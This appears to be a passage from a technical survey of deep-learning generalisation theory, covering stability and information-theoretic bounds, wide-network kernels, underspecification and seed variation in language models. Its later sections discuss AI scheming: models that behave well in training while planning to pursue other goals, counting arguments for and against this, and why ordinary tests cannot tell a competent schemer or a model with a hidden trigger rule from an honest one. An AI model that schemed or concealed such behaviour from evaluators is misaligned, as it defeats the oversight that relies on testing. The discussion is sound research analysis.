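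Deep networks have non-convex losses, so even a step on the same example can push the two runs apart, by a factor of up to $1+\alpha_t\beta$. The proof for this case relies on a delay. The probability that training has met the changed example by step $t_0$ is at most $t_0/n$, and until then the two runs are identical. If the step sizes shrink at least as fast as $c/t$, they are already small when the runs start to diverge. For a loss between 0 and 1, and with $q=\beta c$,

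$$\varepsilon\le\frac{q+1}{q\,(n-1)}\,\big(2cL^2\,T^{q}\big)^{1/(q+1)} .$$

The table gives both bounds for 60,000 examples, with $L=1$ and $c=1$.

| Passes | Convex, steps of 0.01 | Non-convex, steps of $1/t$, $\beta=1$ | Non-convex, steps of $1/t$, $\beta=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.012 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.037 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.12 | 28 |

The third column looks better than the second only because its steps shrink so quickly. Over a hundred passes, they add up to about 16, compared with 60,000 for constant steps of 0.01. The theorem also requires values of $L$ and $\beta$ that hold everywhere in the space of weights, which are generally unavailable for deep networks.

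### Worst-case stability ignores the labels

Uniform stability must hold for every possible sample, so its constant $\varepsilon$ is the same for true and random labels. Because the gap on random labels is 90 percentage points, $\varepsilon$ must be at least 0.9 for Zhang and colleagues' training procedure. They conclude that training for many passes is not uniformly stable in practice. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) agrees that uniform stability cannot explain large deep models, but suggests that a weaker, data-dependent notion might.

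In Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, worst-case and average stability differ greatly. A training point scores about 36 if the classifier trained on it and about 4 if another point took its place. Both scores are positive, so the classifier almost always labels the point correctly either way, and the average change in error equals the tiny true generalisation gap. Uniform stability also has to cover a test point with the same signal and the opposite noise. That test point scores about −28 when the original point is in the sample and about 4 when it isn't, so its error changes from 1 to 0 and the uniform constant is close to 1.

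*Data-Dependent Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) includes the data distribution and the starting weights in its definition of stability. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable*, Lei, Wang and Yuan (2026) measure stability by the average squared distance between the weights learned from neighbouring samples. They don't need a limit on the loss's slope, because a smooth, non-negative loss has small gradients wherever it is small. Their bound is therefore tighter when training reaches a low loss quickly, and how quickly it does so depends on the labels.

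Lei and colleagues also address a conjecture by Hardt and colleagues that momentum speeds up training but may harm generalisation. For smooth convex losses, they prove that momentum weakens the stability bound by at most a constant factor, of order $(1-m)^{-3/2}$ for a momentum setting of $m$. At the usual 0.9 this factor is about 32, which would make a numerical guarantee much weaker, though it matters little for a rate of convergence.

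### Lessons from convex problems

In *stochastic convex optimisation*, each example defines a convex function of the weights with limited slope. The learner searches a ball of radius 1 for weights whose population risk is nearly the lowest possible. In 2009, Shai Shalev-Shwartz and others found such problems where uniform convergence fails but a stable method still finds such weights.

*SGD Generalizes Better Than GD (And Regularization Doesn't Help)* (Amir, Koren and Livni, 2021) describes the basic construction. Each example $z$ is a list of $d$ fair coin tosses, 0 or 1, and the loss is $\sum_k z(k)\,w(k)^2$. With 20 examples and 5 million coordinates, there is a 99 per cent chance that some coordinate is 0 in every example. Setting that coordinate's weight to 1 and the rest to 0 gives an empirical risk of zero but a population risk of 1/2. The problem is still easy to learn, because all-zero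 weights have zero population risk, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also built a version in which the only minimum of the empirical risk generalises poorly.

Adding a penalty of $\lambda\|w\|^2/2$ solves even that version, because it makes the minimiser stable. The remaining instability adds a term of order $1/(\lambda n)$ to the population risk, and the penalty itself adds a term of order $\lambda$. With $\lambda=1/\sqrt n$, their sum is of order $1/\sqrt n$, regardless of the number of coordinates.

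A single pass of stochastic gradient descent also learns these problems, for a different reason. Each step uses an example that has not yet influenced the weights, so its gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the population risk. If the loss has a slope of at most 1 and there are 10,000 examples, the average of the weights over the pass has an expected risk within 0.01 of the best. This argument doesn't require stability. Amir and colleagues note that stochastic gradient descent is unstable on one such problem but still learns it.

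Full-batch gradient descent, which uses the whole sample at each step, can do much worse. Amir and colleagues prove that for some problems its excess risk after $T$ steps of size $\eta$ is at least a constant times

$$\min\Big\{\eta\sqrt T+\frac{1}{\eta T},\;1\Big\}.$$

The first term grows with how far unstable training can move the weights, and the second is large if training stops too early. Keeping both below 0.01 takes on the order of 100 million steps, compared with 10,000 for stochastic gradient descent. With $\eta=1/\sqrt T$, a sensible choice for reducing the empirical risk, the excess risk never falls below a constant. Adding a penalty doesn't reduce the number of steps required. The construction uses a number of weights exponential in the sample size and losses with sharp corners, which the smoothness condition of Hardt and colleagues excludes. It therefore limits what can be assumed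 in general, but gives no reason to expect the same difference on photographs.

Stochastic gradient descent has an implicit bias, in one sense, if it behaves as if it minimised the empirical risk plus a hidden penalty. *Can Implicit Bias Explain Generalization?* (Dauber, Feder and colleagues, 2020) shows that such a bias cannot explain the method's success on convex problems in general. In linear regression, gradient descent ends at the minimiser nearest its start. The paper first constructs a smooth convex function with a flat region of minimisers on which this does not happen. It then extends the result to rule out any reasonable penalty that is the same for all data distributions.

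Dauber and colleagues next let the penalty depend on the distribution. In one of their problems, a huge set of solutions has the same empirical risk and the same penalty as the solution that training finds. Minimising the empirical risk within a set that large can fail to learn, yet stochastic gradient descent succeeds. Training is stable in their examples, so stability explains generalisation where these penalties do not. These are also worst-case constructions, and a hidden penalty may still explain generalisation in particular problems, as the shortest-vector result does for linear regression.

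### How much do the weights reveal about the sample?

The *mutual information* $I(W;S)$ measures how much the trained weights $W$ reveal about the sample $S$. It is zero if the procedure ignores its data. In 2017 Aolin Xu and Maxim Raginsky proved that, for losses between 0 and 1,

$$\mathbb E\big[R(W)-\hat R(W)\big]\le\sqrt{\frac{I(W;S)}{2n}} .$$

This is the PAC-Bayes formula with mutual information in place of the divergence. It corresponds to the best possible prior, the distribution of the trained weights averaged over all samples. Knowing that prior requires knowing the data distribution.

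Unlike uniform stability, mutual information depends on the labels. When a network trained on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels has a generalisation gap of 0.9, the inequality requires at least 81,000 nats of mutual information, or 1.6 per image. A random label from ten classes contains 2.3 nats, so this is consistent with the network having stored most of its labels.

The mutual information $I(W;S)$ can be infinite when the weights are real numbers and training adds no noise, so theorists analyse a noisy copy of the training run. The noise limits how much information the weights carry about the sample, but it also changes the loss, and the bound includes a term for each effect. Reducing the batch size shrank the actual generalisation gap but increased earlier bounds of this type.

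Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) correct this trend in *Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD*. They move the weights mainly in flat directions, along which the loss hardly changes, and let the move depend on the whole training run. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, their estimate is only slightly above the true gap in cross-entropy loss. It also follows the gap as batch size, step size, label noise and network size vary.

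These values are far from vacuous, but they cannot certify a network because the formula contains gradients and second derivatives of the population risk, which Peng and colleagues estimate from validation images. They acknowledge this limitation. They also report that the information part of the bound almost vanishes in their experiments, so nearly all of the value comes from the penalty for moving the weights.

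That term can match the generalisation gap for an uninteresting reason. In their main plots, Peng and colleagues set a trade-off parameter to $10^9$, which makes the formula move the trained weights almost exactly to the initial weights plus the average movement over all samples. Those weights don't depend on the sample, so their expected gap is zero. The term measures the difference between this move's effects on the training loss and on the loss on new data. Before any approximation, the expected value of that difference is the generalisation gap itself.

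### Very wide networks

Sanjeev Arora, Simon Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, derived a bound that separates true labels from random ones and needs no trained network. They consider a very wide ReLU network with one hidden layer, small random initial weights and squared loss, and train only the hidden layer. Each weight then moves so little that the output stays almost linear in the weights. Training behaves like linear regression with a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, called a *kernel*. For inputs of length 1, the kernel's values on the sample form the matrix

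$$H_{ij}=\frac{x_i\cdot x_j\,\big(\pi-\arccos(x_i\cdot x_j)\big)}{2\pi}.$$

To fit a vector of labels $y$, the weights travel a total distance of about $\sqrt{y^\top H^{-1}y}$. Combining this with a Rademacher bound for networks close to their initial weights limits the population risk, for a suitable bounded loss, to

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,y^\top H^{-1}y}{n}}$$

plus terms that shrink as the sample grows. This fills a gap left by the norm bounds, since the distance from initialisation follows from the data and the procedure and nobody has to measure it afterwards.

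If $H$ has eigenvectors $v_i$ and eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, then $y^\top H^{-1}y=\sum_i(v_i\cdot y)^2/\lambda_i$. This sum is small when the labels lie mostly along directions with large eigenvalues. If labels of $\pm1$ lie entirely along a direction with eigenvalue $n/10$, the sum is 10, and with 10,000 examples the main term is 0.045. Random labels spread over all directions, so their sum averages $\sum_i1/\lambda_i$. The eigenvalues add up to $n/2$, so this average is at least $2n$, which makes the bound about 2 or more and therefore vacuous. When Arora, Du and colleagues randomised more of the labels in two-class subsets of MNIST and CIFAR-10, the main term and the test error rose together.

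The theory assumes that the kernel stays fixed, which excludes feature learning, and it requires enormous width. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks*, extend the approach to deep networks with squared loss and smooth activation functions, a class that excludes ReLU. They prove that such networks reach the best possible rate of learning for targets of a given smoothness. In one typical case, the excess risk falls as $n^{-1/2}$ if the width is at least of order $d\,n^{5/2}$ for $d$-dimensional inputs. For 60,000 images of 784 pixels, this is about $7\times10^{14}$ units per layer, even if we ignore a constant that grows exponentially with depth. The theorem establishes a rate but gives no numerical guarantee for networks of ordinary size.

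Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, let the kernel change during training. For squared loss and infinitesimal steps, they prove that the change in the network's test predictions is a linear function of the change in its training predictions. Errors in directions where training removed no loss have no effect on any test prediction, which is one explanation of how a network can tolerate noisy labels. In their experiment the kernel drifted by up to 4.8 times its initial size, far more than fixed-kernel theory allows. But the linear function depends on the kernel between training and test inputs throughout training, so the result explains a run after the fact and doesn't bound the population risk in advance.

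### Every set of weights visited in one run

Another group of bounds covers all the weights that the optimiser visits in a single run. Leroux and colleagues show that most of them share a template. Let $\mathcal W_S$ be the set of weights visited when training on sample $S$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, and up to constants,

$$\sup_{w\in\mathcal W_S}\big[R(w)-\hat R(w)\big]\lesssim\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Complexity}(\mathcal W_S)+\mathrm{Information}(S,\mathcal W_S)+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}} .$$

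The complexity term describes the geometry of the path. It can be based on the number of small balls needed to cover the path, or on the total length of the shortest tree that joins the visited points. The term is lower for a run that settles into a few tight clusters than for one that keeps wandering.

Nagarajan and Kolter's impossibility theorem does not apply here, because it concerns bounds that use one class for all typical samples. That class contains the classifier trained on $S$, so the bound must cover that classifier's failure on the flipped sample $S'$. In the template, a run on $S'$ has its own set of visited weights, which need not include the classifier trained on $S$.

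The bound needs a penalty for this freedom. Otherwise we could choose the set that contains only the final weights. A single point has no geometric complexity, so the bound would guarantee a small gap for any procedure, even one that returns the lookup table. The information term prevents this because it is large when the visited weights contain a lot of information about the sample.

Leroux and colleagues describe the information term as essentially intractable for stochastic gradient descent and Adam on deep networks. A 2026 result by Mario Tuci and others replaces it with a stability constant $\beta_n$, which limits how much the losses along the path can change when one example changes. For losses between 0 and 1, one version is

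$$\mathbb E\sup_{w\in\mathcal W_S}\big[R(w)-\hat R(w)\big]\le\beta_n^{1/3}\Big(4+2\,\mathbb E\sqrt{2\ln\big(1+4L\sqrt n\,E\big)}\Big),$$

where $E$ is the length of the shortest tree and $L$ now limits the slope on the visited set.

The cube root loosens the bound considerably. If $\beta_n$ is 0.02, the value for one pass in the convex case, the bound is already 1.09 for a tree of length zero, while the ordinary stability theorem gives 0.02 for the final weights alone. If $\beta_n$ were as small as $1/n$, then 60,000 examples, a slope of 1 and a tree of length 10 would give a bound of 0.32. The survey reports no numerical values for trained networks.

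The stability constant is again a worst case over all samples, so it is the same for true and random labels. The bound can differ between them only through the slope and the tree, and both enter through the square root of a logarithm. In the last example, making the tree a thousand times as long raises the factor in brackets only from 12.6 to 15.3.

### The complexity of a single update

*Learning in the Right Directions* (Rana, Das and colleagues, 2026) studies the updates an optimiser can make instead of the functions a network can compute. It measures how well random errors in the gradient, at a given point in training, can line up with any update the optimiser might choose. Together with a bound on curvature, this measure gives a lower bound on how much the population risk falls in the next step. The lower bound can be positive, but the theorem requires a batch that has not influenced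 the current weights, so it doesn't cover the generalisation gap that builds up when training reuses data.

The experiments are also limited as evidence. In six settings of a regression problem with four possible data points and a three-parameter network, the optimiser with the lower complexity usually had the lower loss. But Rana and colleagues had chosen these settings from preliminary runs in which the rankings by complexity and by loss agreed late in training. They also fine-tuned a language model with 70 billion parameters, using a related score to switch between Adam and stochastic gradient descent. After 100 updates the loss was 1.087 nats per token, against 1.167 for Adam alone. They present the score as a heuristic, without a guarantee.

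### Prequential regret

In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) measure complexity with prequential coding, the older scheme that requential coding improves on. They divide the training set into blocks and, for each block, count the bits needed to encode its labels with a network trained only on the earlier blocks. The *prequential regret* is the total of these counts minus the bits needed to encode all the labels with the final network.

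Yang and colleagues computed the regret for 540 residual networks on CIFAR-10, varying depth, batch size, weight decay and dropout. Its linear correlation with the generalisation gap was 0.92 for both loss and error rate. An estimate of the information in the weights had correlations of only 0.25 for loss and 0.08 for error rate. On CIFAR-100, the regret also tracked the gap closely across 99 networks, apart from three that had barely fitted their training data.

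This success is less surprising than it looks, because the subtracted part takes hardly any bits when a network fits its training set almost perfectly. The regret is then close to the total loss on each block before training has used it, so every block acts as a test set for an earlier network. The marginal-likelihood bound is likewise roughly a sum of error rates at smaller sample sizes. The regret has the advantage of using the actual training procedure, so it can vary with the optimiser and the starting weights.

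Yang and colleagues also prove that the expected regret is at least as large as a certain description length of the trained weights. The proof assumes that the final network gives the training labels at least as high a probability as one could infer from the weights alone. This assumption can fail for networks that underfit or memorise strongly, and nobody can check it directly for a deep network.

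The last step turns the description length into a bound on test error. Yang and colleagues take a fixed pool of examples and split it at random into $m$ for training and $n$ for testing. Their code has to specify the split as well as the weights, which takes about 39,000 bits for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training and 10,000 test images. These extra bits alone make the bound vacuous. The theorem rules out a given number of test errors only if a random split would produce such a result with probability below $\delta/2$ divided by the number of possible splits. If a network gets every training example right and every test example wrong, a random split puts all $n$ errors on the test side with probability 1 divided by the number of splits, which is above the threshold. A positive regret lowers the threshold further, so the theorem allows a test error of 100 per cent whatever the regret is.

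Allowing some training errors doesn't help. A second theorem, for randomised training, includes the same kind of penalty for the split and is also vacuous for a network without training errors. The case for prequential regret therefore depends on the measured correlations.

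## What does the gap mean for judging a trained model?

A held-out test set is enough to estimate a finished model's error rate, without a theory of capacity. With 10,000 held-out examples, the size of the CIFAR-10 test set, Hoeffding's inequality puts the model's population risk at most 1.2 percentage points above its error rate on those examples, with 95 per cent confidence. If the model makes no mistakes on them, its population risk is below 0.03 per cent at the same confidence. The 2022 compression bound for CIFAR-10 certifies an error rate of at most 16.6 per cent, and only for a compressed network.

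Held-out data give a weaker guarantee when developers use them to choose between models, because the candidates then form a hypothesis class. Picking the best of 1,000 raises the margin of error from 1.2 points to 2.2. This guarantee is still tight, so a capacity bound is mainly useful for explaining generalisation. A test score applies to one network, whereas an explanation should also cover the networks that the same procedure would produce from a new sample or different starting weights.

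### One input in a million

Test scores and generalisation bounds both concern the average loss on data from the training distribution. Suppose two models behave identically except on a set of inputs that together make up one in a million draws from that distribution. The first model handles these inputs correctly and the second does something disastrous. Their error rates differ by only 0.0001 percentage points. A held-out set of 10,000 examples has about a 1 per cent chance of containing even one of these inputs, and raising that chance to 95 per cent would take about 3 million examples.

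Capacity bounds are also nearly the same for the two models. The second model might be the first with an added rule, such as "if the input contains this pattern, do that", which takes 100 bits to describe. For a one-kilobyte model and 60,000 training examples, those bits raise the description-length bound on the gap from 21.5 to 21.6 percentage points.

Yet a service that handles ten million requests a day would meet about ten of these inputs daily. If the loss counts every error as 1, a disastrous mistake has the same weight as a trivial one. The one-in-a-million figure also holds only while conditions stay the same. If an attacker submits enough of these inputs to make up a tenth of the total, the two models' error rates differ by 10 points. In general, if a change in conditions makes no input more than $K$ times as common, the population risk can grow by at most a factor of $K$. Here $K$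 is 100,000, so even a very small certified risk gives little protection.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that ordinary training produces models with similar test scores that behave differently outside the test data. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models with equally good held-out performance. Misleading training data are a different problem. One skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink marks that surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions, and using the ink would have helped any model score well on those data. An underspecified procedure can produce models with different flaws from one run to the next.

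They trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a more accurate image model already trained on a much larger dataset. They tested both groups on heavily corrupted images and on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings. The table gives each group's average accuracy and the standard deviation across its models.

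| Test images | ResNet-50 average (%) | ResNet-50 deviation (points) | BiT average (%) | BiT deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 | 0.1 | 86.2 | 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7 | 2.4 | 55.5 | 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 | 0.8 | 46.2 | 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 | 0.7 | 51.5 | 0.8 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 | 0.3 | 72.3 | 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 | 0.2 | 52.0 | 0.5 |

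The ResNets differed from one another more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A network's accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict how well it would handle corrupted ones. Two ResNets with almost the same accuracy disagreed on the labels of 16 per cent of ordinary images and 51 per cent of ObjectNet images.

Most of the drop in accuracy is still common to all the networks. Pixelation lowers the ResNets' accuracy by 56 points on average, so a developer would discover most of the drop by testing any one of them on pixelated images. The differences between seeds matter for a developer who has tested one network and wants to deploy another trained by the same procedure.

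The medical examples are closer to real use but smaller. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten models to detect eye disease, again changing only the random initialisation. Two gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four camera types in the training data, but their reliability clearly differed for a fifth. In a similar test on skin conditions, models differed in accuracy on particular skin types, though sampling noise could explain most of this variation.

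D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing directly for each behaviour an application requires. Possible tests include scoring subgroups separately, testing under changed conditions, and comparing a model's outputs on pairs of inputs that differ in one respect. A tighter generalisation bound would not replace these tests, because it would still limit only the error rate on ordinary images, where the 50 networks already performed almost equally.

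### Do language models depend on the seed?

Repeating the experiment with language models takes a lot of compute. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released *PolyPythias*, 45 additional training runs of Pythia, a family of open language models, with nine new seeds for each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The seed determines both the initial weights and the order of the training text.

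*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) compared the predictions of the 410-million-parameter models. Two of the nine new seeds produced models that differed much more from the others. Training loss jumped suddenly in both runs, and van der Wal and colleagues had already identified them as performance outliers, so an ordinary evaluation would have detected them.

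*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) found a subtler difference among the 14-million-parameter models when it studied how they learn to tell which meaning of an ambiguous word fits its context. Performance improved in much the same way for every seed, but the most important attention heads, the components that carry information between words, were in different layers depending on the seed. Two models can therefore have the same ability but implement it differently, which could matter on inputs the test doesn't include.

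Other results show more stability. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) trained models with three seeds and compared their grammatical judgements across 3,264 combinations of grammatical phenomenon and training configuration. The median difference between the best and worst seed was 0.020 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about one percentage point of accuracy for a model well above chance. In a tenth of cases the difference was at least 0.160, or about 8 points. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) found strong similarities in the large-scale internal structure of four models with different seeds, although one part developed differently.

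Model size may explain some of the variation. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how far models' next-token predictions diverged at different stages of training. The predictions first became more alike, then diverged, then slowly became more alike again. Larger models reconverged faster, and the smallest never did. Predictions converged more reliably for frequent words and function words than for rare words and content words. Larger models might therefore be less underspecified on average while still disagreeing about rare inputs, which have little effect on average loss. The PolyPythias models are all tiny by current standards, so they are weak evidence about how much two frontier models trained by the same procedure would differ.

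### Counting the models that could have resulted

In AI safety, the most worrying version of the two-model example is *scheming*. A scheming model behaves well in training because it plans to pursue other goals later. It could pass every test and behave differently from an honest model only when it detects an opportunity to act on those goals.

Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, discussed a *counting argument* for expecting training to produce a schemer. A model that gets high reward without scheming needs fairly specific goals, whereas almost any long-term goal could give a model a reason to scheme. So there are "more" schemers than non-schemers among the models that do well in training, and training would probably produce a schemer. Carlsmith puts more weight on a looser version, in which the many ways to end up with a schemer make the possibility worth taking seriously unless there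 is some reason training would avoid it.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning predicts overfitting. A network must compute something fairly specific to generalise, but it can do anything at all on new data if it merely fits the training set. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible answers to each, so the number of functions that fit the training set is

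$$19{,}999^{\,100{,}000{,}000-992}.$$

A function drawn uniformly from this set would solve about one in 20,000 new problems, yet trained networks do generalise on this task. Belrose and Pope attribute this mismatch to the *principle of indifference*, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when there is no known reason to favour any of them. Without that principle, they see little reason to expect scheming, and they put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at "perhaps 0.1% or less".

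Their parody makes a mistake similar to reading a vacuous VC bound as a prediction that a network will fail to generalise. Both mistakes come from considering every function the network could compute and ignoring which ones training is likely to produce.

### What should one count?

One reply in the essay's comments is that Belrose and Pope should have counted settings of the weights instead of functions, because more settings produce a simple function than a complex one. Suppose a model has 1,000 bits of memory. A general rule for addition takes up 200 bits and leaves the other 800 free, so $2^{800}$ settings contain that rule. A table of the training answers takes up 600 bits. Even if the other 400 bits can produce any behaviour on new problems, only $2^{400}$ settings contain the table. Counting settings therefore predicts generalisation, as the volume hypothesis does.

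The corrected count may still favour schemers. Steven Byrnes, another commenter, regards counting and simplicity as two ways of making the same argument. An instruction that reads "the goal is helpfulness" needs more bits than one that stops after "the goal is" and uses whatever happens to be in memory as the goal. Almost all such goals would be unwanted, and training would not remove them if the model could work out that giving the right answers served its goal. Byrnes assumes a powerful AI that can already plan this way. He also accepts that deception takes extra computation, which would count against schemers, though perhaps only very slightly, if training favours fast computations.

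Another exchange in those comments concerns a video-game agent trained to collect a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand edge in training, and the agent learned to go right instead of seeking the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training levels fixed this, even though a huge number of other rules also fitted the new levels. One commenter takes this as evidence that the number of possible rules is a poor guide to what networks learn. Byrnes replies that such a simple agent could not have schemed anyway, so the example doesn't test the disputed step.

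*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) traces the disagreement to the choice of sampling process, using a paradox due to the mathematician Joseph Bertrand. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle and pick a chord at random. The probability that the chord is longer than the triangle's side is

- 1/3 if one picks the chord's two endpoints at random on the circle;
- 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the chord at right angles to it;
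- 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle.

Each sampling method is uniform over something, so "at random" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the method. The essay treats counting arguments as some evidence about AI goals, but as weaker evidence the less the assumed sampling resembles real training.

A commenter objects that friendly goals would be rare under almost any method that doesn't build in a preference for them. The reply is that perhaps only a tiny fraction of the possible genomes for an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs readily. So a property that is rare among the possibilities can still be common among the results of selection. But this doesn't show that training selects for friendly goals as strongly as evolution selects for legs.

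### What generalisation results can settle

Research on generalisation rules out the crudest counting argument, because networks don't behave like uniform draws from the functions that fit their training data. It also gives reasons to doubt that counting weight settings instead is accurate enough. In experiments by Pakman and colleagues, gradient descent outperformed typical random fits, and Liu and colleagues showed that the starting weights can change test accuracy by almost 30 points. The relevant distribution is the one that the actual training procedure produces, and nobody has worked it out for the goals of a large model.

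Evidence that networks generalise well cannot settle how likely scheming is, because an honest model and a competent schemer would both score well on ordinary tests. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{schemer}\mid\text{score})}{P(\text{honest}\mid\text{score})}=\frac{P(\text{score}\mid\text{schemer})}{P(\text{score}\mid\text{honest})}\times\frac{P(\text{schemer})}{P(\text{honest})}.$$

If both kinds of model are equally likely to get a given score, the first factor on the right is 1 and the score doesn't change the odds.

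For the same reason, refuting the counting argument removes one ground for expecting scheming but does not establish a probability of 0.1 per cent. A probability that low needs its own support, and Belrose and Pope briefly offer some. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle cues. This kind of argument is more useful because researchers can test it. But networks also fit random labels when the loss rewards them for it, so the tendency is not absolute. We would need to know whether anything in a model's training rewards such a sharp change.

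### The 2026 debate over theory

*The paper that killed deep learning theory* argues that the random-label experiments by Zhang and colleagues ended hope of explaining deep networks with classical learning theory, though it admits that its title exaggerates. A companion essay gives a similar role to Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem on uniform convergence. When asked, its author said the old theory would have been supported if networks had failed to fit random labels, or had needed perhaps 100 times as many steps to fit them as to fit true labels.

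One commenter objects that a standard textbook from 2014 already contained a solution, since it covered PAC-Bayes bounds and *nonuniform learning*, the general form of the level-by-level argument behind the norm bounds. On this view, the experiments only showed that theorists needed a better measure of complexity. The objection is logically correct, but the obvious candidate measures, based on weight norms, then did badly in experiments.

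Another commenter compares deep learning theory to physics before the Second World War, when partial theories and toy examples did not yet fully explain the sun. The essay's author replied that physicists in the 1930s already knew what the sun was made of and roughly how it produced energy, whereas deep learning theory has no equivalent. A better comparison might be Lord Kelvin's 19th-century estimate that the sun was about 20 million years old. More work of the same kind could not have corrected it, because Kelvin didn't know about radioactivity or relativity.

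Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, are more hopeful, but they want a different kind of theory. In their proposed *learning mechanics*, researchers would look for laws of training, much as physicists look for laws of motion, and would value accurate predictions of typical behaviour over worst-case guarantees. They accept that networks are probably biased towards simple functions, and argue that explaining this bias requires studying training closely.

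Researchers have found one such law for several optimisers that use the full dataset at each step. Training closely follows gradient flow with an added penalty on the curvature of the loss, and the strength of the penalty depends partly on the step size. This describes part of what an optimiser contributes, but Simon and colleagues list two related problems as open: how such changes in the training path affect the finished network, and whether networks minimise some definite measure of complexity among the functions with low loss.

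The clearest practical success is a method for choosing training settings for wide networks. The fixed-kernel theory, which excludes feature learning, applies when one divides the output of a network of width $N$ by $\sqrt N$. Dividing by $N$ instead, with suitable step sizes, lets the weights move by an amount that doesn't shrink with width, so the network still learns features. Greg Yang extended this idea to deep networks in a series of papers called *Tensor Programs*. The resulting rules keep the best step size nearly constant as width grows, so engineers can tune a small model and use the same settings for a large one.

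*Quick Paper Review* (2026), by the same writer as the essay on Zhang and colleagues, considers this too little to justify the title of Simon and colleagues' paper. It notes that a toy model is enough to derive such rules, and that learning mechanics offers no hope of understanding the algorithms inside any particular network, or of auditing one. A few days later, the writer partly relented in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, after reading more of the work behind Yang's results. This work had made testable predictions that were confirmed in practice. The writer still calls the two negative results "genuinely damning" for the older bounds, and does not think the newer work explains why overparameterised networks generalise.

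A commenter on *Quick Paper Review* argues that theorists should concentrate on the structure of data, because sophisticated theories of training have had so little success with the largest models. The reviewer replies that a rock cannot generalise from any amount of data, so the learner must matter too. Simon and colleagues want theories of both the data and the learner.

Even a successful learning mechanics would mostly predict aggregate quantities, such as the loss of a typical training run. Like a generalisation bound, it would give little information about a model's behaviour on one input in a million. Simon and colleagues expect help with individual networks to come from *mechanistic interpretability*, the attempt to identify the features and algorithms inside a trained model. They describe that field as still largely qualitative and hope a theory of training could show when its assumptions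 hold. One such assumption is that a network represents each feature as a direction in its internal activity.
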